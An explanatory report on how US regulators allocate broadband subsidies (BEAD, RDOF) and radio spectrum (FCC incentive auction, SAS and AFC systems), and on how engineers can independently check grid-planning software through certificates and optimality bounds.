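In 2021 the US Congress provided $42.45 billion for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs it. The 56 states and territories invite bids from internet providers and choose the winners, subject to NTIA's approval.

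Eligibility depends on a map kept by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator. The map lists the homes and businesses that could have a connection, and providers report which of them they can serve. NTIA's *BEAD FAQs V21* (2026) defines a location as *unserved* if it can't get reliable service of at least 25 megabits per second (Mbps) for downloads and 3 Mbps for uploads, with a delay of no more than 100 milliseconds. An *underserved* location can get that service, but not 100 Mbps for downloads and 20 Mbps for uploads.

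The number of eligible locations has fallen by more than half since 2022, according to preliminary data in Bauer, Nam and colleagues (2026), *Indicators and Methods for the Assessment of BEAD Implementation and Broadband Policy*. Private investment and other subsidy programmes connected many of them. Others dropped out because NTIA began to accept unlicensed fixed wireless, a radio link to the home on frequencies that anyone may use. Homes that already had this service then counted as "served", although their connection had not changed.

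Under the original rules, fibre had priority up to an "extremely high cost per location threshold" set by each state. Above that threshold, the state could consider other technologies on an equal footing, according to NTCA's *Broadband Infrastructure Playbook* (2024), written for rural providers.

Industry groups offered states free help in setting the high-cost threshold. WISPA, an association of wireless providers, paid for a calculator from the Vernonburg Group, whose policy chief argued for "a reasonable upper per-location limit" on fibre spending, according to Fierce Network's *WISPA underwrites tool for state broadband offices to calculate high-cost thresholds*. The Fiber Broadband Association released its own model, built with the consultancy Cartesian and described in the Benton Institute's *Fiber Broadband Association and Cartesian Expand BEAD Funding Resources*. Vernonburg also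 used Cartesian's fibre models, so the rival tools shared some of their engineering. A lower threshold would open more places to WISPA's members and leave fewer for fibre companies, so states had reason to examine either tool's default settings closely.

### The lowest-cost rule

NTIA's *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (2025), issued on 6 June, ended the preference for fibre and cancelled all provisional awards. It gave states 90 days to run another round of bidding, open to every technology, and submit the results. One of NTIA's examples of waste was Nevada, which had set its threshold at $200,000 and had 24 project areas costing $100,000 or more per location.

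States now had to give priority to projects that offer 100/20 Mbps and "can easily scale speeds over time", unless the cost was excessive. Among competing priority projects, they had to choose the combination of bids with the lowest total cost to the programme. That combination may include a bid that is not the cheapest for its own area. Suppose one provider bids $4 million for area X, another bids $7 million for area Y, and a third bids $10 million for both. The state has to take the third bid because the other two total $11 million, even though half of the third bid, $5 million, is more than the first provider bid for X. With hundreds of overlapping bids, finding the cheapest combination becomes another hard optimisation problem.

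A state could weigh other qualities, such as network speed or an earlier completion date, only for bids whose amount per location was within 15% of the lowest. If the lowest bid were $2,000 per location, a fibre bid of $2,300 could still win on speed, but one of $2,400 could not. Bidders could also leave out locations they considered too expensive, and the state then had to look for someone else to serve those locations.

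The rules still let state officials judge whether a technology could "scale" in a particular area. A fibre bid could beat a much cheaper satellite bid if the state found the satellite project did not qualify for priority. SpaceX, which runs the Starlink satellite service, challenged many states' plans and argued that its low bids should have won more locations.

The argument for the lowest-cost rule is that money saved on one remote home can connect several others, and satellite service needs no trench. But the rule is based only on the subsidy paid today and leaves out what it might cost to replace a network later. Osoro and colleagues, who study much poorer countries, consider fibre the only future-proof option. If they are right, some of the networks built with the cheapest awards may need another subsidy when households want faster service.

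### The cost model behind the approvals

NTIA did not set a national price limit, but it reserved the right to reject excessive costs. In September 2025, two people familiar with the reviews told Broadband Breakfast that NTIA was applying a more specific test, comparing the winning bids with a model of what broadband should cost in each state (*How NTIA is Asking States to Revise BEAD Plans*, 2025). The model was based on data from CostQuest, which maintains the federal list of locations. States had to justify in writing any project area that cost more per location than 65% of the projects in the model. Above the 85th percentile, they had to negotiate the price down. Above a third, higher limit, they had to seek new bids and take the cheapest.

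An apparent NTIA memo rejected the term "price cap" and said the agency was using each state's own data to find unreasonably expensive projects. But the Nebraska Broadband Office confirmed to Telecompetitor that it had received "guidance around limits of funding per location" (*What BEAD Frontrunner States Tell Us About the Federal Award Approval Process*). Some Nebraska providers then withdrew their applications, and the state negotiated with others.

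A percentile limit is a poor test of whether a bid is wasteful. If every bid matched the model exactly, 35% of areas would still need a written justification and 15% would face renegotiation, because some places cost more than others. An island community might exceed the limit even if its provider had found the cheapest route. A better test would compare each bid with the model's estimate for that area.

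Christopher Mitchell, who runs a community broadband initiative, criticized the limits as a "secret cost cap", and other critics feared that the model relied on an outdated list of locations. The agency has not published the model, so broadband bidders can't rerun it the way power developers in MISO can rerun a connection study with the operator's own data and rules.

Alaska shows how much money depended on these reviews. The provider Quintillion had tentative awards of more than $127 million, partly for fibre to an island in the Bering Sea. Broadband Breakfast's *BEAD Plans Approved* (2026) reports that the final figure was nearly $48 million, while the number of locations fell by only 82, to 1,028. Funding per location therefore fell from roughly $114,000 to about $47,000. The first bid may have been inflated, or Quintillion may now have to pay more of the cost itself.

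The software used in BEAD appears fairly conventional. NTIA used the cost model and required states to use its Environmental Screening and Permitting Tracking Tool, which identifies exemptions from environmental review and generates draft documents. Neither the restructuring notice nor the press reports on the cost model mention machine learning. They also don't identify the software each state used to compare bids, so some states may have used trained models. There is no documented case here of a trained model or language-model agent choosing who received a BEAD award.

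### Awards and construction in late 2026

NTIA approved the last state plan, from Illinois, on 25 August 2026. *With all BEAD Plans Approved* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the 56 plans would serve 3.79 million locations for $18.19 billion, with fibre for 63% of locations and satellite for 22%. The average subsidy is about $4,800 per location, far below the amounts in the Alaskan and Nevadan disputes.

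NTIA credits its reforms with saving an estimated $21 billion, according to *Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth Announces 50 BEAD Final Proposals Approved* (2026). Some of that money would have gone unspent under the old rules too, because far fewer locations were left to connect. Hawaii is a cleaner comparison because it will reach the same locations for $31 million in federal funds instead of a planned $95 million, according to Clark in *All 56 Federal Broadband Plans Approved. Construction Comes Next*.

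The restructuring also caused delays. Michigan had already run a full selection round with 392 applications when NTIA made it start again. By 26 August it had signed contracts with 17 of its 29 winners, each of which has four years to substantially finish building. Virginia had signed with 19 of its 22 winners, and construction in Hawaii was under way. In early September most states and territories were still working on their final agreements.

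Some winners have since withdrawn from BEAD contracts, and NTIA has a separate process for replacing them (Neenan, 2026, *NTIA Focused on Making New BEAD Round as Accurate as possible*). Other winners reported disrupted fibre orders earlier in the year, as data centres bought up American-made cable. Manufacturers have assured NTIA that they can supply the programme.

### The Rural Digital Opportunity Fund

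An earlier programme, the FCC's Rural Digital Opportunity Fund, shows what can go wrong between an award and a working connection. In late 2020 the FCC held a *reverse auction* for the fund, in which the subsidy on offer falls each round and the provider willing to accept the least wins. The FCC announced $9.2 billion in support over ten years, for 180 winning bidders and about 5.2 million homes and businesses. The auction software followed fixed rules and needed no machine learning.

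The FCC applied these rules to poor data. It identified eligible areas from providers' coverage reports for whole census blocks, the smallest areas in the US census, and counted a block as served if a provider could reach a single home in it. Other blocks qualified although they did not need support. In July 2021, after complaints that the programme would pay for broadband to car parks and well-served urban areas, the FCC wrote to winning bidders offering them the chance to give up such areas.

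The FCC also left most of the vetting until after the auction. Bidders filed a short application to take part, and only the winners had to submit detailed technical and financial plans. A company could therefore win with a low bid before anyone had closely examined whether it could build the network. In August 2022 the FCC rejected the applications of LTD Broadband, which had won the most money, $1.3 billion, and Starlink, which had won $885 million. It concluded that they had failed to show they could deliver the promised service.

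Clark reports that roughly a third of the winning providers eventually defaulted. This figure counts companies, so it doesn't show how many households lost a promised connection. While an award stood, other programmes generally treated the area as taken care of, so a default could leave its residents years behind their neighbours. Earlier vetting would have caught some of the weak bidders, but only correcting the data would have removed the car parks from the list.

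### Correcting the map

BEAD inherited part of this problem. Some homes still lack adequate service because a provider defaulted under another programme, or because the map wrongly showed them as served during BEAD bidding. On 3 September 2026 NTIA announced a supplemental round for these homes, using some of the unspent money. It waited for a newer FCC map, then sent states tentative lists of eligible homes on 6 November (Neenan, 2026, *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*). The whole process should take about nine months.

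Even the number of such homes is uncertain. NTIA estimated about 477,000 in September, but in October an NTIA official expected between 600,000 and 1 million. Keith (2026), in *NTIA Estimates Up to 1 Million Locations May Need Broadband Funding*, explains that the lower estimate appeared to cover only unserved locations. A research institute's estimate of about 1 million included all locations that would have qualified in the main round.

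Each state first has 30 days to review its list and adjust it using its own records. Providers, local governments and non-profit groups then have 30 days to challenge entries, and the state has another 30 days to decide, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). Challengers can only argue that a location already has service and should be removed. There is no separate rebuttal round.

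These rules are better at catching homes wrongly included on the list than homes wrongly left off. A provider has a commercial reason to object when a listed home already has good service, since the subsidy could pay for a competitor. But a resident who has no service and is left off the list cannot file a challenge, and a county or charity acting for her cannot use one to add her address. She depends on the state to notice the omission during its own review.

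Challenges can also make the map less accurate. In BEAD's original process, providers and others could have locations ruled ineligible by claiming they already had service. NTIA now suggests some of these claims were misreported or overstated, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Nation’s Largest Broadband Grant Program Launches Second Funding Round*. A household could therefore lose eligibility because of a claim by a company that never intended to connect it.

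A field check is the obvious remedy because it provides evidence independent of the provider's reports. An inspector can look for a cable or test a wireless signal at the address, and a resident who has service can run speed tests. A resident without service can order it and see whether the provider carries out a standard installation, which NTIA's notice defines as one that begins within 10 business days with no charge for extending the network. A refusal would be strong evidence that the map is wrong.

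Visiting a million addresses would be slow and expensive, but a state could check a random sample. With 400 of the addresses that the map shows as served, it could estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points. It could then focus further checks on the areas or providers with the worst results. The sample would not correct the entries for homes nobody visited, though.

Large providers have network records and staff who can prepare a challenge in 30 days. A small county may have neither, and a household without internet access may never see a list the state publishes online. States also differ in how well they know their own territory. NTIA has asked them for lists of projects they know have failed, which helps most where the state kept good records.

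The supplemental round funds only unserved locations, so it excludes underserved ones even when everyone agrees that their service is poor. More accurate maps would not make these locations eligible. Jordan Arnold, Washington's state broadband director, said that failed projects in his state had left roughly 1,000 underserved locations that the new round can't fund, according to Saxena (2026), in *Four State Broadband Directors Say BEAD's 'True-Up' Round Won't Finish the Job*.

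NTIA will also cap each state's funding at the average cost per location in its approved plan, multiplied by the number of newly eligible locations. Carol Mattey, a former FCC official, pointed out that these averages include cheap satellite connections, while the remaining homes may be among the hardest to reach (Keith, 2026, *BEAD Enters Cleanup Phase With More Broadband Gaps to Fill*). In Michigan, satellite awards of about $1,500 per location lower the state's average from roughly $5,100 to $4,600.

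At the national average of $4,800 per home, a state with 100 newly eligible homes would receive up to $480,000. Home C in the earlier example would use more than a third of that. States can ask for a waiver in "extraordinary circumstances", but they do not have to connect every location on the list.

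## How software assigns radio spectrum under a regulator's tests

The FCC's rural broadband auction followed its rules but started from a poor map. The FCC also lets software allocate *radio spectrum*, the range of frequencies that wireless signals use, and it did far more of its checking in advance than it had for the auction. Nearby transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other, so someone has to decide who may transmit where, and how strongly.

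### Fitting television stations into fewer channels

In 2016 the FCC began an *incentive auction*, in which it bought broadcasting rights from television stations and sold the freed frequencies to mobile companies. *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown, 2017) reports that the auction paid 175 broadcasters $10.05 billion and raised $19.8 billion in revenue. The stations that kept broadcasting had to fit into 14 fewer channels, a process engineers call *repacking*.

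A 2012 law made this possible by guaranteeing each station coverage without interference on some channel, though not necessarily its current one. If stations had owned their existing channels, a single owner could have blocked the sale of a nationwide band to hold out for a high price.

This was a reverse auction, like the later one for rural broadband, so the FCC's offer to each station fell in steps. An owner could leave the auction at any step and keep broadcasting, so there had to be room for every station that left. Before each reduction, a program checked whether the station would fit alongside those that had already left. If it wouldn't, the offer stopped falling and the FCC bought the station's rights for that amount.

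*Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation* (Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal, 2017) gives an example with three stations in a north–south line. The central station, C, interferes with both N and S, but N and S are too far apart to interfere with each other. One remaining channel has room for N and S together or for C alone. Suppose N's owner values its rights at $10 million, S's at $6 million and C's at $12 million, and the FCC always offers C one and a half times as much as the others because C interferes with more stations. When the offer to N falls to $10 million, N leaves the auction and keeps broadcasting. C no longer fits, so the FCC buys its rights for $15 million. S can still share the channel with N, so its offer keeps falling until S leaves too, at $6 million.

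The owner of a single station could bid sensibly without understanding the software. Offers could only fall, and the best strategy was to stay in the auction until the offer dropped below the station's value.

### Why a channel plan is easy to check

The real problem involved 2,990 stations in the United States and Canada and about 2.6 million forbidden combinations, such as station A on channel 20 with station B on channel 21. The solver's developers wrote it as a *satisfiability problem*, a list of true-or-false conditions that must all hold at once. The variable x(A,20) is true if station A uses channel 20. Two typical conditions are

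x(A,20) or x(A,21) or x(A,22)

not x(A,20) or not x(B,21)

The first condition requires station A to use one of its three permitted channels, and the second rules out the forbidden combination. The full problem, with every station included, had 73,187 variables and 2.9 million conditions.

Finding a valid plan can take an extremely long time, as can finding the shortest trench. But however the solver found the plan, a program can easily check it by confirming that it contains none of the listed forbidden combinations.

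The check is this easy because the FCC simplified its rule. According to Leyton-Brown and colleagues, it takes days of computing to work out how many viewers would lose reception under a complete channel plan. The FCC instead considered stations two at a time, and accepted a pair of channel assignments if neither station spoiled reception for more than 0.5% of the other's audience. A plan could therefore pass even if five neighbours each affected 0.4% of a station's viewers, up to 2% in all. In simulations, however, the combined interference was never much above 0.5%.

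The FCC's solver, SATFC, ran eight search programs in parallel. Its developers used machine learning to choose the programs' settings, but SATFC itself is a solver, not a trained model that guesses whether stations fit. When it finds that a set of stations fits, it lists a channel for each station, and anyone with that list can check the assignments. It also reuses earlier results, because if a set of stations fits, any smaller set drawn from it must fit too.

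### When the solver ran out of time

The FCC wanted to lower its offers at least twice a day, which left about a minute for each check. In simulated auctions, SATFC solved 96% of the harder problems within that limit, compared with 80% for the best off-the-shelf satisfiability solver. Fewer than 3% of the problems in the main television band were this hard, and a simple method solved the rest.

When time ran out, the auction software assumed that the station did not fit and stopped lowering its price. In the three-station example, a timeout on S would have made the FCC buy S for $10 million, although it needed only C. *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum* (2017) explains that a timeout on a station that does fit makes the FCC buy a station unnecessarily or pay too much for it. But a timeout can't cause interference, because the stations that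 stay on the air already have a valid plan. Leyton-Brown and colleagues add that most timeouts occurred on sets of stations that really did not fit.

The savings from a better solver are less certain. In national simulations by Newman and colleagues, auctions with the simplest possible checker cost $5.1 billion more on average than auctions with SATFC. The best off-the-shelf solver is a fairer comparison. *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives* (Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues, 2023) reports that using it could have raised the average cost by more than 20%. Both papers come from people who built SATFC or advised the FCC, and the results depend on assumptions about what stations were worth to their owners, but the solver and simulators are public, so others can test different assumptions.

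The auction also had a stopping rule, which let the FCC reassign channels only if mobile companies' bids covered the costs. The FCC first tried to clear 21 channels, which would have cost $86.4 billion, but the companies bid only $23.5 billion. The rules then required a smaller target, and the auction ended at its fourth attempt, with 14 channels.

### Outside checks on the auction

Before the auction, the FCC released preliminary versions of SATFC and of the program that generated the forbidden combinations. TV Technology's *Latest FCC Auction Software Sucks Up Computer Power* noted that a test needed about a terabyte of disk space. Its columnist Doug Lung doubted that many individuals would attempt one, but expected broadcasters' associations to do so. According to the Smith Institute's own account, *From TV channels to mobile wireless*, the FCC also hired the institute, a British mathematical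 consultancy, to verify the bidding algorithms, the optimisation models and the generation of the constraints. The account gives no figures for errors found.

Broadcasters objected mainly to the data that went into the solver. The FCC predicted each station's coverage with a program called TVStudy. According to Next TV's *Appeals Court Denies Broadcaster Auction Challenge*, the National Association of Broadcasters argued that the FCC had unlawfully changed the prediction method and that stations could lose many viewers. In *Nat'l Ass'n of Broadcasters v. FCC* (2015), the D.C. Circuit held that the law allowed the FCC to use TVStudy with updated data, but it did not decide whether every prediction was accurate. If TVStudy had underestimated a signal's reach, SATFC could have produced a plan that passed every check and still caused interference.

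The FCC therefore allowed for corrections. According to the FCC, 987 stations had to change channels over 39 months. In its *Incentive Auction Closing and Channel Reassignment Public Notice* (2017), the FCC promised each of them a letter stating whether it predicted that the station would lose more than 1% of the population it served. Stations could later apply for a different channel or for wider coverage.

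### Radios that need permission to transmit

The incentive auction happened once. In two other bands, software grants and withdraws permission every day.

In the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS), at 3.5 gigahertz (GHz), naval radars have first claim on the spectrum. Companies that bought priority licences come next, and everyone else can use the remaining spectrum for free. A *Spectrum Access System* (SAS) coordinates their access. A base station registers its position, antenna height and other technical details with an SAS and requests a frequency and a power level. The SAS uses a *propagation model*, a formula for how a signal weakens over distance and terrain, to estimate the interference the station would cause. It grants the request if interference to protected users would stay within the limits set for them.

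Navy ships move, so coastal sensors are used to detect their radar. Under the FCC's rules, a Spectrum Access System (SAS) has five minutes after a detection to stop devices from using the frequency or move them to another one. A device must obey an instruction to stop, change frequency or reduce power within a minute.

In the 6 GHz band, *automated frequency coordination* (AFC) systems mainly protect fixed microwave links, whose users include utilities and emergency services. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, explains that only standard-power devices need an AFC system's approval, while low-power indoor devices have separate rules. A standard-power Wi-Fi access point reports its location, the margin of error in that location and its antenna height. The AFC system looks up nearby links in the FCC's licence records and returns a list of channels with a maximum power for each.

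The FCC's limit allows predicted interference of up to a quarter of the microwave receiver's own background noise. Received power is proportional to transmitted power, so if an access point at 4 watts would cause interference equal to the noise, the AFC system can offer it only 1 watt on that channel. The access point has to renew its permission daily, so the operator of a new microwave link doesn't have to find nearby access points and ask their owners to turn them down. An access point that loses contact with its AFC system must shut down by the end of the following day.

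SAS and AFC systems are solvers that assign spectrum by applying set formulas to reported data. Their results can still be wrong if an installer enters the wrong antenna height or the propagation model handles the terrain inaccurately. An overly conservative model also keeps radios off frequencies they could safely use.

### How the FCC approves the software

Companies run these systems, and the FCC approves each company's system separately. The stages were similar in the two bands:

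| Stage | SAS, 3.5 GHz | AFC, 6 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| Published requirements | FCC rules for the band | Rules in 2020, call for proposals in 2021 |
| Conditional approval | Six companies in the first wave | 13 in 2022 |
| Laboratory tests | Five had passed by September 2019 | Testing began in August 2023 |
| Trial outside the laboratory | Limited commercial deployment | Online public trial |
| Full approval | Four in January 2020 | Seven in February 2024 |

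The Defense Department, whose radars could be affected, was consulted on the SAS reviews, Fierce Network reported. During the limited deployment, each company had to tell the FCC when it started, whether it would use approved radar sensors, and whom incumbents should contact (Inside Towers, 2019). The FCC then reviewed the companies' deployment reports. *FCC Green Lights Full Scale SAS Commercial Deployment* (Halm and Moelter, 2020) dates the first certifications to 27 January 2020. Amdocs had passed the laboratory tests but was not among the four companies certified.

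The FCC (2024) required AFC systems to undergo a laboratory test and a public trial. Two industry bodies, WInnForum and the Wi-Fi Alliance, wrote the test plan and the FCC approved it, according to a press release carried by IoT Global Network. The chair of WInnForum's test group was a vice president of Federated Wireless, which was itself seeking approval. The industry had the expertise to write a good test, but applicants who help write one may leave out a problem that none of their systems can handle.

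The public trial partly made up for this, because outsiders could try the systems and challenge the results. However, they sent their challenges to the company under test, according to the National Law Review, so they depended on it to take errors seriously. The FCC made the final decision. Later applicants face the same process. The Benton Institute's *Conditional Approval of Axon Networks' 6 GHz Band Automated Frequency Coordination System* reports that Axon cannot start commercial service until it has passed both parts of it.

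Approval comes with continuing duties. AFC operators had to set up a central channel for complaints about harmful interference. Approval lasts five years in both bands, after which the FCC can refuse to renew it. But complaints are a weak measure of how well the systems work, because a utility whose microwave link drops out for a few seconds may blame the weather. Even if it suspects Wi-Fi, it has to trace the signal to one access point among many.

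### New rules and fewer operators

Mobile carriers want the FCC to allow higher power in CBRS. Andy Clegg, a former Google engineer who helped create the CBRS framework, objects that stronger signals would interfere with neighbouring channels, and that neither the FCC's rules nor the SAS standards cover this kind of interference. "The spectrum access systems have no way of dealing with this," he said at an event held to oppose the change, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CBRS Proponents Reiterate Opposition to Higher Power* (2026). An SAS that passed every certification test in 2019 was tested under that year's power limits, so the FCC will need new requirements and tests if it raises them.

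On 29 January 2026 the FCC changed its 6 GHz rules to allow a class of devices that can move around and transmit at higher power, provided they avoid certain frequencies inside exclusion zones (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Opens 6 GHz Band to Higher-Power, Outdoor Devices*, 2026). Federated Wireless (2026) plans to calculate the zones by extending its AFC system, using methods it describes as "patented, proprietary". Outsiders therefore can't inspect the methods the way they could inspect SATFC, but a laboratory can still compare the zones with the FCC's requirements.

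Britain will use AFC somewhat differently. Ofcom, the communications regulator, will let Wi-Fi use frequencies from 6,585 to 7,125 megahertz without priority, and AFC systems will keep them free for future 6G mobile transmitters when needed, according to Telecompaper's *UK moves ahead with AFC-driven upper 6 GHz Wi-Fi*. This arrangement would be much harder to make with permanent licences.

The number of SAS operators is shrinking. Google, one of six authorised companies, will close its system on 10 June 2027 (Neenan (2026), in *Google Exiting CBRS Spectrum Management*). Federated Wireless already had about 85% of the market in June 2026. It has told Google's customers to move early, because a last-minute rush could interrupt their service (Neenan (2026), in *CBRS Users Should Plan Early for a Spectrum Manager Switch, Federated Says*). Federated stands to gain from the move, but service could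 indeed be interrupted, since these radios cannot transmit without an SAS. An error in Federated's software would now affect most of the band's more than 442,000 devices.

### What long-term planners cannot copy

Several conditions made it reasonable for the FCC to rely on this software. An AFC system has a narrow task, and the FCC settled the rules before anyone used it. A tester can give it the position of an access point and a set of microwave links, and compare its answer with a correct one worked out beforehand. If the system makes a mistake in service, an operator can correct it and the access point will receive new instructions within about a day, far less time than it would take to remove a transmission line.

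The FCC's incentive auction was hard to reverse once owners had sold their rights and stations had moved. It worked because the rules were fixed and there was a safe assumption for unsolved cases. When the SATFC software could not determine whether a station would fit in the remaining channels, the FCC assumed it would not, which risked paying too much but did not risk interference. Grid planners have no equally safe assumption. If they treat an unsolved case as an overload, customers may pay for a line nobody needs, and if they treat it as harmless, the grid may fail.

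The FCC also knew where the television stations were, but grid planners have to estimate who will need power in ten years. A laboratory can't test a grid-planning program against actual demand in 2038, and forecasts can change substantially. ERCOT's demand forecast for the Permian region more than doubled between 2021 and 2024.

Interconnection studies are a better candidate for certification, because much of the work is calculation under written rules. A regulator could publish model grids with known overloads and require software such as SUGAR to find them, propose upgrades that work and divide the costs correctly. It could keep some test cases secret so suppliers couldn't tune their software to them, and repeat the tests whenever the study rules changed.

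## Checking a finished plan independently of the program that made it

A certification test shows how a program handled the test cases. Engineers can also check each plan the program later produces, without trusting or understanding the program. They need only the plan, a model of the grid and the written requirements. As with a television channel plan, checking a grid plan is much easier than finding one, because the engineers just have to test the set of lines the software proposed.

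### The sequence of checks for a grid plan

Engineers usually check the input file first, because this is quick and simulating a fault with a broken file wastes time. A simple program can look for a line that ends at a bus missing from the model, a power station that produces more than its capacity, or a 50-mile line with the reactance of a 5-mile one. It won't find a wrong but plausible figure, such as a limit of 250 MW for a line that can carry only 200 MW.

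The full AC power flow comes next, and it shows whether a set of consistent inputs describes a grid that works. Take a single line from a power station to a town. Engineers measure such systems in *per unit*, as multiples of a reference value. Here 1 per unit of power is 100 MW, 1 per unit of voltage is normal voltage, and the line's reactance x is 0.25. If the power station holds its own voltage at normal, the line loses no energy and the town's equipment has no effect of its own on voltage, then

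P = sin(2θ) / 2x and V = cos θ

where P is the power delivered, V is the voltage in the town and θ is the angle between the voltage waves at the two ends.

| Power delivered (MW) | Voltage in the town (% of normal) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 97 |
| 160 | 89 |
| 200 | 71 |
| 210 | No solution |

If the line's limit is 250 MW, all four cases would pass a DC power flow check because it assumes normal voltage everywhere. The AC equations show that at 160 MW the voltage is below 95%, a common lower limit, and that the line cannot deliver more than 200 MW. Planners might add capacitor banks, which raise the voltage, or build a second line.

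Planners then repeat the calculation under the N-1 criterion, which cut the rating of the three-bus grid from 375 MW to 250 MW. They also test some double failures, because two circuits often hang from the same towers, and because a circuit breaker may fail to open, which forces breakers further away to disconnect more equipment. They can't test every pair, because a grid with 10,000 components has about 50 million pairs, and testing them at one second each would take more than a year and a half.

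Choosing which pairs to test therefore requires judgment. MISO starts from the list in its regional plan and updates it for changes to the grid. According to its presentation to the DOE forum, applicants, line owners and neighbouring grid operators may propose more failures, so an outsider can point out one that is missing.

All these calculations describe the grid after the faulty equipment has been disconnected. In the first fraction of a second, a short circuit can draw many times the normal current, which a breaker has to interrupt. New power stations add to that current. If a breaker can interrupt 40,000 amperes and a fault next to it already draws 38,000, a new station that adds 3,000 will exceed the breaker's limit, even if every power-flow result is acceptable. In MISO, the transmission owners calculate these currents and identify the breakers that would need replacing. Too little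 fault current is also a problem, because protective relays may not detect the fault, and the electronics that connect solar farms and batteries can become unstable on a weak grid.

Finally, a stability study tests whether the grid can get from its state before a fault to its state afterwards. During a nearby fault, a generator can't deliver its power, so its turbine speeds it up. With typical inertia and at full output, the generator gains about 1,350 × t² degrees on the rest of the grid in t seconds. That is 3 degrees if the breakers clear the fault in 0.05 seconds, but 54 degrees if a stuck breaker delays clearing to 0.2 seconds. Suppose the generator starts 30 degrees ahead and its connection returns to full strength after the fault. It will then fall back into step only if the fault lasts less than about 0.19 seconds. A power flow calculated for the grid after the fault would be the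 same whether the fault lasted 0.05 or 0.2 seconds. Where power electronics matter, engineers also run *electromagnetic transient* simulations, which calculate the voltage waveforms in steps of microseconds.

### How far a plan is from the cheapest

A plan can pass all of these checks and still waste money. A regulator could judge its cost by comparing it with the cheapest possible plan, but that plan may not be known. It is often easier to prove that no plan can cost less than a certain amount.

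Suppose a region needs 500 MW of new transmission capacity and has four candidate lines. For simplicity, this example adds the capacities of the lines together, which would not be accurate for a real grid.

| Candidate | Capacity (MW) | Cost ($ million) | Cost per MW ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 260 | 52 | 200,000 |
| A2 | 260 | 52 | 200,000 |
| B | 150 | 33 | 220,000 |
| C | 100 | 24 | 240,000 |

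A program proposes buying lines A1 and A2 for $104 million. If planners could buy fractions of a line, the cheapest way to get exactly 500 MW would be to buy 500/520 of the two A lines, for $100 million. Mathematicians call this version of the problem a *relaxation*, because it drops the requirement to buy whole lines. Every real plan is still allowed in the relaxed problem, so no real plan can cost less than $100 million. The optimality gap is (104 − 100) / 104, or 3.8%.

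Prices give another way to prove the same limit. None of the candidates costs less than $200,000 per MW, so any combination that provides 500 MW must cost at least 500 × $200,000 = $100 million. In symbols, let cₖ and aₖ be the cost and capacity of candidate k, let yₖ be 1 if the plan includes it and 0 if not, and let D be the capacity needed. If a price λ satisfies cₖ ≥ λaₖ for every candidate, then

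Σ cₖyₖ ≥ λ Σ aₖyₖ ≥ λD

This is an example of *duality*. Finding the price that gives the highest limit is called the *dual problem*. A real planning model has thousands of conditions, each with its own price.

Anyone can check the price without knowing where it came from. A price of $190,000 also passes the test but proves only that a plan must cost at least $95 million. A price of $210,000 fails because the A lines cost less than that. An unreliable program might therefore supply a weak bound, but a careful checker would reject a false one.

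The proposed plan is the cheapest despite the $4 million gap. Any plan with both A lines costs at least $104 million. Every other plan includes at most one A line. With only one, planners would need 240 MW from B and C, and the total would be $106.6 million even if they could buy part of C. Solvers close gaps by splitting the problem into cases like this, but a large planning problem may have too many cases to finish. On a plan the size of ERCOT's $13.77 billion 765-kV option, a remaining gap of 3.8% would leave room for more than $500 million of possible savings, so a regulator might reasonably ask for a longer run.

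### Certificates and their limits

A bug can make a solver report a plan as the cheapest when it isn't. To guard against that, some solvers can produce a *certificate*, a record of the proof that another program can check step by step. For the four lines, the certificate would contain the two cases and a set of prices for each. The checker confirms that the cases cover every plan and that the prices prove the stated limits. It doesn't search for anything, so its code can be short enough for people to inspect line by line.

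An exact checker also avoids rounding errors. Solvers commonly accept a value within 0.00001 of a whole number as whole. In the usual formulation for choosing new lines, yₖ is 1 if line k is built and 0 if not, and the line's flow may deviate from the flow equation by at most M(1 − yₖ). If M is 1 million MW and the solver accepts 0.99999 as 1, the flow on a new line may be off by as much as 10 MW.

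Satisfiability solvers such as the FCC's SATFC need certificates mainly when the answer is no, because there is then no channel plan to check. Suppose stations C and N interfere with each other and channel 20 is the only one left for either. The conditions are:

- C is on channel 20.
- N is on channel 20.
- C is not on channel 20, or N is not on channel 20.

The first and third conditions together imply that N is not on channel 20, which contradicts the second. A certificate for a hard problem may contain millions of such steps, but a program can check each one. Many satisfiability solvers write these certificates in a format called DRAT, and researchers have developed one called VIPR for integer programs. Commercial integer-programming solvers generally report a bound without a certificate that another program can check.

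AC power flow is much less suited to certificates. A proposed operating state is still easy to check by substituting its voltage and angle at every bus into the equations. But it is hard to prove that no cheaper state exists, or that no valid state exists at all, because the AC equations are *nonconvex*, meaning that the average of two valid solutions may not be valid.

For example, the equations for the line to the town have two solutions at 160 MW, with the town's voltage at 89% or 45% of normal. Their average is 67%, but at that voltage the line would deliver about 199 MW, not 160. A solver that improves its answer in small steps can get stuck at the best nearby solution and miss a cheaper one elsewhere. Mathematicians can relax the problem so that averages count as valid, which makes it possible to prove a lower limit on the cost of any plan. However, the cheapest relaxed answer may be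 a state that no real grid could be in, and then the limit may be far below the cost of any real plan.

A 3.8% gap calculated from a DC power flow bound doesn't prove that the real gap is 3.8%. DC power flow ignores losses, which can make a plan look too cheap, but it also assumes normal voltage, which can rule out operating states that the real grid could use. An AC program's failure to converge doesn't prove anything either, because there may be no solution or the program may have started from a poor guess.

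### When a second program adds little

A regulator who can't get a certificate may ask for another program to check the plan. How much this helps depends on what the two programs have in common. Suppose each misses 5% of serious errors. If their misses are unrelated, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of serious errors will get past both. But if four of those five percentage points come from mistakes in a data file that both programs read, at least 4% will get past both, so adding the second program reduces the share of missed errors from 5% to 4% at best.

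A second auction program using the FCC's broadband map, for example, would have offered the same subsidies for car parks. Separate data files don't help if the programs share an unsuitable model. If both use DC power flow, neither will detect low voltage. Even products from competing companies may contain the same library for solving equations, and a bug in it could then affect both.

An auditor should use an independent source or method for whatever she has most reason to doubt. If she doubts the line ratings, she can get them from the owner's equipment records. If she doubts the solver, she can verify its certificate with a simple checker. Neither would help if everyone involved shared a mistaken idea of how the grid or its customers behave.
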